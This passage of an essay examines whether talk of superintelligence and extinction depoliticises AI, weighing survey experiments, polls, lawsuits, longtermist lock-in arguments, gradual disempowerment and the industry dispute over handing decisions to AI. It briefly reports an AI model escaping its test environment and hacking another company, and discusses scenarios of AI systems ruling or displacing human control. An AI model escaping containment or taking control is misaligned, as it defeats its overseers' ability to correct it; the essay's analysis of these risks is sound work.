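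One result in the second experiment was in the opposite direction: readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, so three or four would pass the usual test of significance by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, the drop narrowly missed significance, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

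This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about biased or misleading AI. However, survey participants could rate both dangers eight out of ten, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for one inquiry has to choose between them. O'Sullivan and the AI Now Institute are mainly worried about this kind of institutional choice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

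A little evidence about institutions comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which followed months of prominent warnings about extinction. O'Sullivan cites the order for its emphasis on powerful future models, but it also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The warnings clearly did not keep present harms out of the order, though nobody can know what it would have contained without them.

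### Support for rules

If a near singularity makes rules seem pointless, an early date should reduce support for them more than a late one. In March 2024, Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran an experiment on forecast dates with 2,440 American adults. Some read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026. Others read the same text with the date 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw no forecast.

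According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), forecasts with earlier dates generally did not increase people's worry about job losses or their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecasts, they found that reading one made people somewhat more worried but did not change which policies they supported. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that, of the individual forecasts, only the one for 2060 raised worry significantly, perhaps because it was the most believable.

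This finding supports neither campaigners' hope that urgency will win backing for new policies nor critics' expectation that it will paralyse people. But if participants didn't believe that AI could replace nurses within two years, the experiment can't show what believing it would do to them. With only about 600 people in each group, it could also have missed a small effect.

A larger experiment did change what people wanted from politicians. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024. Participants read one of three statements by an invented politician, or none. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs, and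 promised to protect workers. A balanced statement combined the two.

Among people who read no statement about AI, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. People didn't become much clearer about what politicians should do, though, since all three statements raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar small amounts.

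The effects were also brief. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining difference between the groups. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed, which may have made participants forget the study's invented politician.

*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a 2026 study of Americans and Canadians, examines beliefs that people already hold. People's beliefs about how AI affects work are correlated with the policies they favour, including policies to slow AI down. The study can't show that the beliefs cause the preferences, but studying people who have held a view for years may tell us more than studying people who have just read three paragraphs.

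### Willingness to act

Besides asking whether participants wanted rules, Battiston and colleagues asked whether they would sign a petition on Change.org, and offered them an optimistic, a pessimistic and a balanced one. Among people who had read no statement, 45% were willing to sign one of the three. Reading the optimistic statement lowered this share by 3 percentage points and reading the balanced one lowered it by 3.5, while the pessimistic statement had no significant effect.

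Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. That is true of their results overall but misleading about the pessimistic statement, which increased demand for intervention without making people less willing to sign. It is puzzling that the balanced statement made people want more intervention but sign less. This may be because each statement ended with a politician promising to take care of the matter, so readers felt they didn't need to. The measure is also weak, since about 43% of all participants said they intended to sign but only about 3% did.

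The best evidence that a story about AI can make people passive comes from Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs, in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026). In survey data from 37,079 people in 38 European countries, those who thought AI destroys more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology. The researchers then ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States, describing AI to some as replacing jobs and to others as creating them. Those who read about replacement trusted democracy less and were less willing to engage politically with future developments in AI.

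This seems to conflict with the petition results, in which optimism discouraged people more than pessimism did. Part of the difference may come from the fact that Granulo and his colleagues compared a gloomy account with a cheerful one, so their result could mean that gloom discourages people or that cheerfulness encourages them. The content of the messages may matter too. Battiston's pessimistic politician promised policies to protect workers, so readers learned about a danger and a possible response together. If people withdraw mainly when they hear about a danger without a response, both results make sense. Neither team tested this explanation, but it fits the history of the ozone layer, where chemists identified a product that people could stop making.

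In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 American adults sets of four messages, drawn at random from eighteen, and asked which would most motivate them to act, for example by contacting a representative, and which would least. The messages covered six themes. Those about jobs and children did best, and those about human extinction did worst.

The ranking can help a campaign choose one advertisement, but it doesn't show that warnings of extinction make people passive, because the method only compares messages with each other. The ranking could be the same whether all eighteen messages moved people to act or none did. Participants were also guessing what would motivate them. The report had already argued that campaigns should avoid mentioning extinction, suggesting that people push away reminders of death and can't connect a machine takeover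 with anything in their own lives.

The focus groups behind the report complicate its advice. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to those jobs with political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. In Colin Hay's terms, they had placed the issue in the private sphere. A warning about work can therefore catch people's attention without making them see the issue as political, even if it never mentions superintelligence.

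Campaigners may not have to choose between warning about present harms and warning about catastrophe. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence of messages worked with all the groups. It began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked another company, and ended with future catastrophes. The groups were small and there was no control group, so the result is only a reason to run a proper experiment.

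### The experiment that nobody has run

Critics object most to the claim that superintelligence is inevitable, but there appears to be no published experiment on the effect of that claim. One would be easy to design. All participants would read that laboratories expect to build superintelligence by 2035. Half would also read that nothing can stop them, and the other half that governments could prevent it by limiting the largest training runs. Researchers could then ask both groups what governments should do, give them the chance to write to a legislator, and count the letters. An open-ended question about what could happen next would show whether the fatalistic version led people to think of fewer options.

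The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that advises campaigners on language, has come close to testing whether the narrative makes people passive. In interviews and focus groups for *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), it told people that AI finds patterns in data and is not conscious as humans are. Participants who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over then began to talk about it as a technology that people can control. The institute now advises campaigners that separating AI from human thinking reduces fatalism.

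The evidence for that advice is thin. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports 36 focus group members in total. Its three survey experiments measured whether 7,867 American adults thought society and government could reduce bias in AI, which is close to measuring whether they felt politically powerless. But the messages tested were about what AI is, the bias in it and who is responsible for it, not whether its future is settled.

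The definition may reassure people for the wrong reason, because a machine doesn't have to be conscious to be hard to control, as I. J. Good's argument shows. Someone who concludes that AI is safely under human control has less reason to demand a treaty. An experiment on fatalism should therefore measure what people come to believe about the danger, as well as how powerful they feel.

Laboratory work on prediction makes it plausible that forecasts can change behaviour. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), an AI's predictions about participants' choices affected how they reasoned about those choices, even after they had repeatedly seen the predictions fail. Predictions from a human expert had a stronger effect. But the participants were making individual decisions. A confident forecast might matter more to a citizen deciding whether to join a campaign, who has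 to guess what thousands of others will do and may take the forecast as a sign that they have given up.

In LMU's press release *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Granulo suggests that telling people AI's future "is not predetermined, but can be shaped through democratic choices" might change their beliefs. The idea is reasonable, and the missing experiment would test it.

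### Demands for a halt

Unlike surveys, the record of 2025 and 2026 can show whether a political debate has narrowed. People widen the options when they propose a decision that others weren't seriously considering. If they only repeat that AI is dangerous, they add to the amount of discussion but not to the options.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Leading researchers and company heads signed it, but it didn't say what anyone should do. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement, counted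 almost 65,000 signatures by the end of the month. The signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

The condition about public support matters more for depoliticisation than the number of names. A purely scientific test would have left the decision to experts, but this condition gives the public a veto even after the experts are satisfied. The signatories didn't all read the statement the same way, however. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The statement also didn't specify who would impose the prohibition or how to measure public support.

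Others have since taken the demand to court. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them developing or releasing new models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* quotes their complaint that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable". The groups rely on a California law against unfair competition, and cite both cyberattacks by AI systems and the danger to humanity. They also quote the companies' own leaders on that danger, using as evidence a story that critics accuse of discouraging political action.

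State governments have made narrower demands. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight more states sued the company over harm to users. They also want an order that would in effect forbid an unsafe intelligence explosion, by barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

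All of these are requests. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* points out that the November suit changes nothing for now, and Florida's motion was still pending when the nonprofits sued. If the plaintiffs won, a judge would make a very large decision under a law about business practices. That would move the decision from companies to a public institution, though one that voters can't remove as easily as a legislature.

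Legislators have so far done more to protect the power to regulate AI than to use it. In July 2025 the US Senate considered a provision that would have withheld federal money from states that regulated AI. According to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 17 Republican governors opposed the provision, and senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. If it had become law, some of the states that now regulate AI companies might have decided they couldn't afford to lose the money.

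Diplomacy has added less. In November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Sharing alerts could be useful, but the Paris Call mostly restates what its signatories were already willing to do. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. His proposal goes further because it includes China and sets a date, but for now he is only asking governments to start deciding. *Qiushi* published a warning about an intelligence explosion in the same month, so a lack of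 public discussion is no longer the obstacle.

### Public alarm and private decisions

In polls, many Americans say they are worried about AI. In September 2026, 73% of American adults told Quinnipiac that they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll published a month later, 64% said that AI was developing too fast and 8% that it was developing too slowly. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* found in 2023 that 49% thought development was too fast. The surveys differ in their questions and samples, so the actual rise may be smaller or larger, but there is no sign that three years of talk about superintelligence have made Americans indifferent.

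Many Americans want the government to act on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Even among people who expected AI's effects to be very positive, 43% agreed. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that three-quarters of 2,000 adults favoured strong regulation, but the institute was about to launch its campaign for a prohibition, so the Annenberg figures are safer to rely on.

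However, people may hold an opinion without voting on it. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from the spring of 2026, argues that negative feelings about AI were still far from becoming concrete demands, and that the subject was not among the twenty issues Americans considered most important. The lawsuits suggest that campaigners have moved faster since then. Democrats also stressed the need to regulate AI as they won back control of Congress in November, although voters had many other reasons to choose them.

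Meanwhile, a few companies have continued to make the largest decisions. After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. Like Anthropic's six-week delay, this was the company's own choice. The timing suggests that legal pressure may have contributed, which would be a political effect, but OpenAI would not need a public body's approval to resume.

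The polls and experiments therefore count most heavily against the societal form of depoliticisation, in which an issue drops out of public discussion. Headlines about extinction did not reduce concern about present harms, and plaintiffs have cited both cyberattacks and human extinction in the same complaint. Most of this evidence is American, and it covers the public better than legislators' timetables.

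In its strongest version, the discursive form holds that presenting AI as fate makes a halt unthinkable. The political record also contradicts this, since tens of thousands of people have signed a demand for a halt. Claims of inevitability may still discourage many others from joining them, but nobody can count those people without an experiment that varies the claims.

Surveys of the public provide almost no evidence about whether the narrative makes governments passive, because that claim concerns the people who take the decisions. Reading five headlines is also very different from spending ten years in a ministry where every briefing describes a race. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words by politicians, civil servants, companies and others in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and found that images of a journey or a race were among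 the four that dominated. When AI is described as a race, people can ask who is ahead, but the finishing line is already fixed. The study shows how officials and the people around them talk, but it doesn't show how that talk affects what officials do. The Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale because it fears losing ground to China, and it might have done the same if nobody had used the word "singularity".

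Researchers could learn more by studying officials. They could compare the options that agencies listed in early drafts of AI rules with those in the final versions, and record why each missing option was dropped. If officials kept rejecting limits on training because they thought the technology was coming anyway, that would support the critics' claim that the narrative makes governments passive. If the reasons were mostly cost, lobbying or competition with China, changing the narrative would have little effect on the decisions.

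## What the critiques change in arguments about the long-run future

If officials reject limits on AI because they think superintelligence is coming anyway, the cost of that mistake depends on how long its effects last. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to future generations, argue that they could last for as long as there are people. Their standard argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI that can do most of the work of human researchers may arrive soon.
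2. The transition to it may settle who holds power and which values last.
3. A settlement of that kind may persist for an extremely long time.
4. What people do before and during the transition can change the settlement.
5. So shaping the transition deserves priority.

Many versions leave out step 4, but without it nobody would have a reason to act on the rest.

### A century of research in ten years

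Thorstad's objections to runaway growth in machine intelligence bear on step 1, but that step can hold without such growth. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask how fast technology would advance if AI came to do as much research as all human researchers together. (William MacAskill, a philosopher, is the best-known advocate of longtermism.) Their model allows for discoveries becoming harder and for researchers duplicating each other's work. In the model, total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to fit a century of progress at recent rates into those ten years. Their conservative scenario assumes that the largest training runs have stopped growing and that AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years.

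The argument is weakest on physical experiments, which nobody can speed up just by thinking harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the effort required tenfold, but they don't derive that number from anything. They also argue that mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still. That progress would be very different from the last century's, which also included penicillin and jet aircraft. They think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, but grant that AI may prove only as important as the internet.

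Fast research would matter politically because people and institutions would not speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The United States would bomb Hiroshima three months after launching the Manhattan Project, and John F. Kennedy would have twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. It would be as if technology kept its usual pace but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A parliament in that position would probably leave many decisions to whoever could act immediately.

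AI could also remove an old check on rulers. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders, but engineers could design automated forces that never refuse. Many critics of the singularity already accept something like step 2. The AI Now Institute, for example, worries that AI is concentrating power in a few companies, a concern that doesn't depend on superintelligence.

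### What could make a settlement permanent

The ruler who unified China in 221 BC called himself the First Emperor and expected his heirs to rule for ten thousand generations, but his dynasty lasted fifteen years. Regimes fall because rivals defeat them, because new technologies and ideas undermine them, or because founders die and their successors want something else. Step 3 needs a reason to think all these causes could stop operating.

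This argument uses Nick Bostrom's concept of a singleton, a world order in which a single agency makes decisions at the highest level and can prevent threats to its own supremacy. That agency could be a democratic world government, a dictator, a superintelligent machine or a set of self-enforcing global rules. A singleton could leave most of life alone and forbid only a few things, such as engineered plagues, but it would have no outside rivals.

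Bostrom calls a civilisation technologically mature when its productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable. His completion conjecture implies that people will reach this stage if development never ceases. No undiscovered weapon or machine would then remain to threaten whoever was in charge.

That leaves decay from within, which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman considered in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that AGI would make it possible to store a detailed account of an institution's values without loss, and to staff the institution with AI systems that do not die or change their aims. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim that this would be feasible, not that anybody will do it.

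Storing the values is the easy part. A computer can keep three copies of each piece of data and, at each check, restore the version that most copies share. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of corruption between checks, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million. With seven copies, the chance falls to about one in 30 billion. These figures assume that errors affect each copy independently, and copying doesn't protect against a mistake in the original.

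Applying the values is harder. Judges still disagree about what the American constitution requires, even though they have the full text. An institution that lasted for ages would also meet situations its founders never imagined. It could learn from them and perhaps change its mind, or it could keep resetting its AI systems to an earlier state and handle the new situations badly. Popper's argument that nobody can foresee future knowledge therefore counts against confident talk of trillions of years. The difficulty would shrink as a civilisation approached technological maturity and faced fewer surprises, though new moral arguments might keep appearing. However, the longtermist argument doesn't depend on trillions of years, because a tyranny that lasted five centuries would be reason enough to take precautions.

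Hui's critique also applies here, because a permanent settlement for the whole planet would politically impose the single global time-axis he criticises. Anyone who shares his worry has a strong reason to care about lock-in, since a singleton with one view of technology could prevent other views from developing.

### Why lock-in requires an open outcome

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill defines value lock-in as an event that causes a single value system, or set of value systems, to persist for an extremely long time. He judges the long-run importance of bringing something about by its significance (how good or bad it is while it lasts), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (how far it depended on what people did). An outcome that would have happened anyway has no contingency, so working for it achieves nothing.

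A person who gives priority to preventing a bad lock-in cannot believe that the outcome is already fixed, so lock-in can be an argument for more politics. People fight harder over a constitution than over an ordinary law because a constitution is harder to change, and the same reasoning applies to rules about who may control very powerful AI.

The reasoning can also encourage a grab for power. If whoever builds superintelligence first will write the rules, each government and company has a reason to try to build it first. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that rivals could agree to share the benefits in advance, while none of them knows who will win. They think that either the United States or China would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. If the value of a share rises with its square root, because the first factories and hospitals matter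 more than later ones, a guaranteed 20% is worth about 45% as much as having everything. A 20% chance of everything is worth only 20% as much, so even a guaranteed 4% would be as good as the gamble.

A government that wanted dominance for its own sake, or thought its rival's values were evil, might still gamble. The parties would also need a way to hold the winner to the bargain. But the example shows why timing matters, since a side that is clearly ahead has much less reason to promise anything.

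### AlgorithmWatch's case against the priority

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, rejects step 5. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accuse longtermists of technological determinism. They argue that longtermists assume AGI will arrive and treat it as a constraint on every other policy, when they should treat its arrival as one outcome that policy can promote or avoid. In their view, people should ask what kinds of AI they want, who should develop it and under what constraints.

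Loi and colleagues' main example is a paper from six months earlier in which MacAskill and Moorhouse had already answered part of the charge. Loi and colleagues quote its remark that relying on aligned superintelligence to solve other problems makes sense in many cases, but omit the next words, "But not always", although much of the paper is about why people shouldn't rely on superintelligence in this way. MacAskill and Moorhouse also forecast a century of progress in a decade only if developers keep scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down. They write that AI "is not a single technology", and that the order in which its methods and products appear is not fully inevitable.

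Loi and colleagues also complain that the paper ignores damage to the environment, and they are half right. The paper warns that explosive industrial growth could wreck ecosystems, and that enough fusion power could warm the planet by tens of degrees, but it doesn't discuss the electricity and water that data centres use now.

The criticism is stronger on the question of who does the shaping. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to empower leaders who are cooperative, humble and morally serious, but don't say who would judge which leaders those are. They suggest that AI researchers could form a union and refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, while other people can vote, choose products carefully and post on social media. One of their proposals for slowing an intelligence explosion is to start it earlier, by speeding up research on algorithms now so that less remains to discover later.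 This may be sound, but few voters would recognise it as a way of slowing down, and they don't say who should decide whether to do it.

Loi and colleagues also object to reasoning like Pascal's wager, in which even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by a nearly infinite number of future people, outweighs every present concern, including human rights. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly argue differently, comparing preparation to home insurance because they think an intelligence explosion is fairly likely and much of the preparation needs few resources. People can also think the future matters a great deal while treating rights as limits on what anyone may do for its sake.

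Loi and colleagues also complain that probabilities of AGI are personal judgements, unlike the observed frequency of heads in coin tosses. That is true of probabilities for every unprecedented event, including the ones that worry AlgorithmWatch. Loi and colleagues describe how human rights violations could erode democracy and leave the world too divided to face existential threats, and they call this path "comparably plausible" to disaster from misaligned AI. This is also a personal judgement of probability. If it is correct, longtermists should spend more on defending human rights.

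### Two futures without a decisive event

In the standard argument, the main questions are settled once a transition is over. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect more gradual change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal over several decades. Researchers may improve their methods quickly, but companies then have to turn those methods into useful products, and customers have to reorganise their work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

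Some adoption has been much faster. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. But Anthropic makes Claude, and software is unusually easy to test. The comparison with electricity still seems reasonable for hospitals and courts, where a mistake can hurt someone and the law requires a person to answer for it.

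If AI is a normal technology, politicians can deal with it through liability law, labour law and competition policy, and correct their mistakes as they go. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning measures that help society withstand many kinds of failure. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' safeguards. Their advice is risky because a parliament that waits for evidence of rapid change may have little time to act once the evidence arrives.

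In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a future that is just as gradual but much worse. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill all these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if no machine ever rebels.

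Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gives an example in *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay that presents his own views. He imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital better than people can, even people who use AI. Human managers only slow the company down, so its owners hand control to the AI systems. Competition pushes other owners to do the same, so machines can come to run the economy without anyone deciding that they should.

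States that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since a government can more easily ignore its citizens when it doesn't need their taxes. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, probably in part because its democratic institutions were already strong. This suggests that people should secure their influence before governments and companies stop needing their work.

In this future, people always have something left to decide, and most of their decisions look sensible, but they lose a little influence each year. Limits on the largest training runs would not be enough to prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, and taxing revenue from AI to support human participation. If nothing is done, the loss of influence could be as hard to reverse as a dictatorship. It would come from competition, which a singleton is supposed to end, so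 a world that avoided one of these dangers could move closer to the other.

### How scepticism and fatalism both lead to inaction

Suppose a political campaign about AI would be worth 1,000 units if an intelligence explosion were certain and its outcome were entirely open. Let p be the chance of an explosion and q the share of its outcome still open to choice. The campaign's expected value from this source is then 1,000 × p × q. Suppose the campaign would also be worth 10 units if no explosion happened, because rules on auditing or competition are useful anyway. With invented numbers, three people might judge it like this:

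| | p | q | Value from shaping an explosion | Value from a world without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.3 | 0.2 | 60 | 7 | 67 |
| Sceptic | 0.01 | 0.2 | 2 | 9.9 | 11.9 |
| Fatalist | 0.9 | 0.002 | 1.8 | 1 | 2.8 |

If the campaign costs 5 units and people consider only the intelligence explosion, neither the sceptic nor the fatalist will join. Better data on research could change the mind of a sceptic who has misjudged what machines can do, but a fatalist who has misjudged what people can do would learn more from a treaty that worked.

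*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who sounds like the fatalist. He tells Teslo that superintelligence is something "which we cannot stop at this point", and expects a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. This is one anonymous conversation, but Teslo reports that such views are not unusual in San Francisco.

The table also shows that replacing fatalism with scepticism does little good. If critics convince the fatalist that people could shape superintelligence but that it is almost certainly a fantasy, q rises from 0.002 to 0.2 and p falls from 0.9 to 0.01, so the value from shaping an explosion rises only from 1.8 to 2.

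The campaign's benefits in a world without an explosion are enough to bring the sceptic back into politics, but not the fatalist, who thinks such a world is unlikely. The fatalist would have to count what the campaign achieves in the years before an explosion, such as better conditions for warehouse workers. The calculation also omits the effect politics can have on p itself, by delaying or preventing an explosion.

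### Whether variety makes AI safer

Hui values technodiversity because he wants people to have more than one future, but variety could also be a safety measure. If all AI came from a single design, one mistake could spread to every system, and a lock-in would preserve it. Aircraft engineers use variety for this reason. The Airbus A320 has two kinds of flight-control computer, with different processors and separately written software, so a single programming error is unlikely to disable both.

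How much variety helps depends on how many failures it takes to cause a disaster. Suppose that five developers each have a 10% chance of building an AI system with a catastrophic flaw:

| | Disaster only if all five systems fail | Disaster if any one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws always shared | 10% | 10% |
| Flaws independent | 0.001% | 41% |

Variety among systems helps greatly if one sound system can catch the others' mistakes, for instance by detecting fraud they missed. It makes things worse if a single flawed system can do irreparable harm, such as designing a virus that nobody can contain. In that case, five independent developers are about four times as dangerous as one. Jiang and colleagues also found that different companies' models are similar, which suggests that today's market offers less protection than you would expect from the number of companies.

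Competition can raise the 10% as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a race rewards whoever takes the most shortcuts and pressures careful developers to lower their standards. A single project would ease that pressure, but whoever ran it might gain enormous power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay from 30 November 2026, praises competition for preventing a concentration of power. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI also admits in the essay that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September did hurt its competitive position. OpenAI wants shared standards so that careful companies don't fall behind.

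The number of rivals, however, is separate from the variety of designs. One airline, for example, can fly an aircraft with two kinds of computer. Governments could jointly limit the most dangerous training runs while supporting many different designs below that limit. Variety of purpose, which matters most to Hui, might weaken the race, because a developer who wants to teach nurses to read scans doesn't need to reach superintelligence first. But greater capability is useful for almost any purpose, including war, so different aims would not end the race unless governments also agreed on limits.

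### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies publicly debated whether people should hand over decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios reporter Mills (2026) wrote in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely give authority to such systems. They reason that if AI proves better than people at tasks such as curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep those decisions to themselves. They point to self-driving cars, which people would have reason to prefer if the cars proved safer than human drivers.

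Mills connected this view with Dario Amodei, who said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept "a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

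Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In his post, much of which is reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he argued that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, that people should not give up self-determination even if the promise is true, and that this applies "word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thinks more automation could save many lives. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Axios stood by its story.

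The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Most of them fit his denial if "turning it over" means letting a machine brake a car or set a dose. But in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested, as one possible economy, that AI systems might distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people. He added that their judgement could derive from human values. Even so, this suggestion is harder to reconcile with his denial, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

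Amodei's argument from autocracy is still the strongest in the dispute because it doesn't depend on AI making bad decisions. The employees Mills describes assume that the best decision-maker should decide. Amodei answers that people are entitled to govern themselves even if someone else would govern them better.

The line between tasks and government is less secure, as Ball's imaginary company shows. If a welfare office lets AI assess one claim, it has automated a task. If it lets AI assess every claim for ten years, and nobody left in the office knows how to assess one, elected ministers may still have the legal authority to change the system but no practical way to do it. Whether people can take back control of a decision therefore matters more than whether someone calls it a task.

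Dean Ball thinks many people in the AI industry expect machines to replace people as the driving force of society. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says they agree because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it good. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Being Against Handoverism* that AI leaders who reject such a handover have no better plan. He considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

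OpenAI's essay moves some way towards that position. It says the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which could rise as safeguards improve. Altman added that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be. This treats the level of machine intelligence as something people can choose. But OpenAI also proposes to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and says what the first threshold should test. Whoever chooses the measure has a lot of influence over where the limit falls, and OpenAI would itself have to obey that limit.
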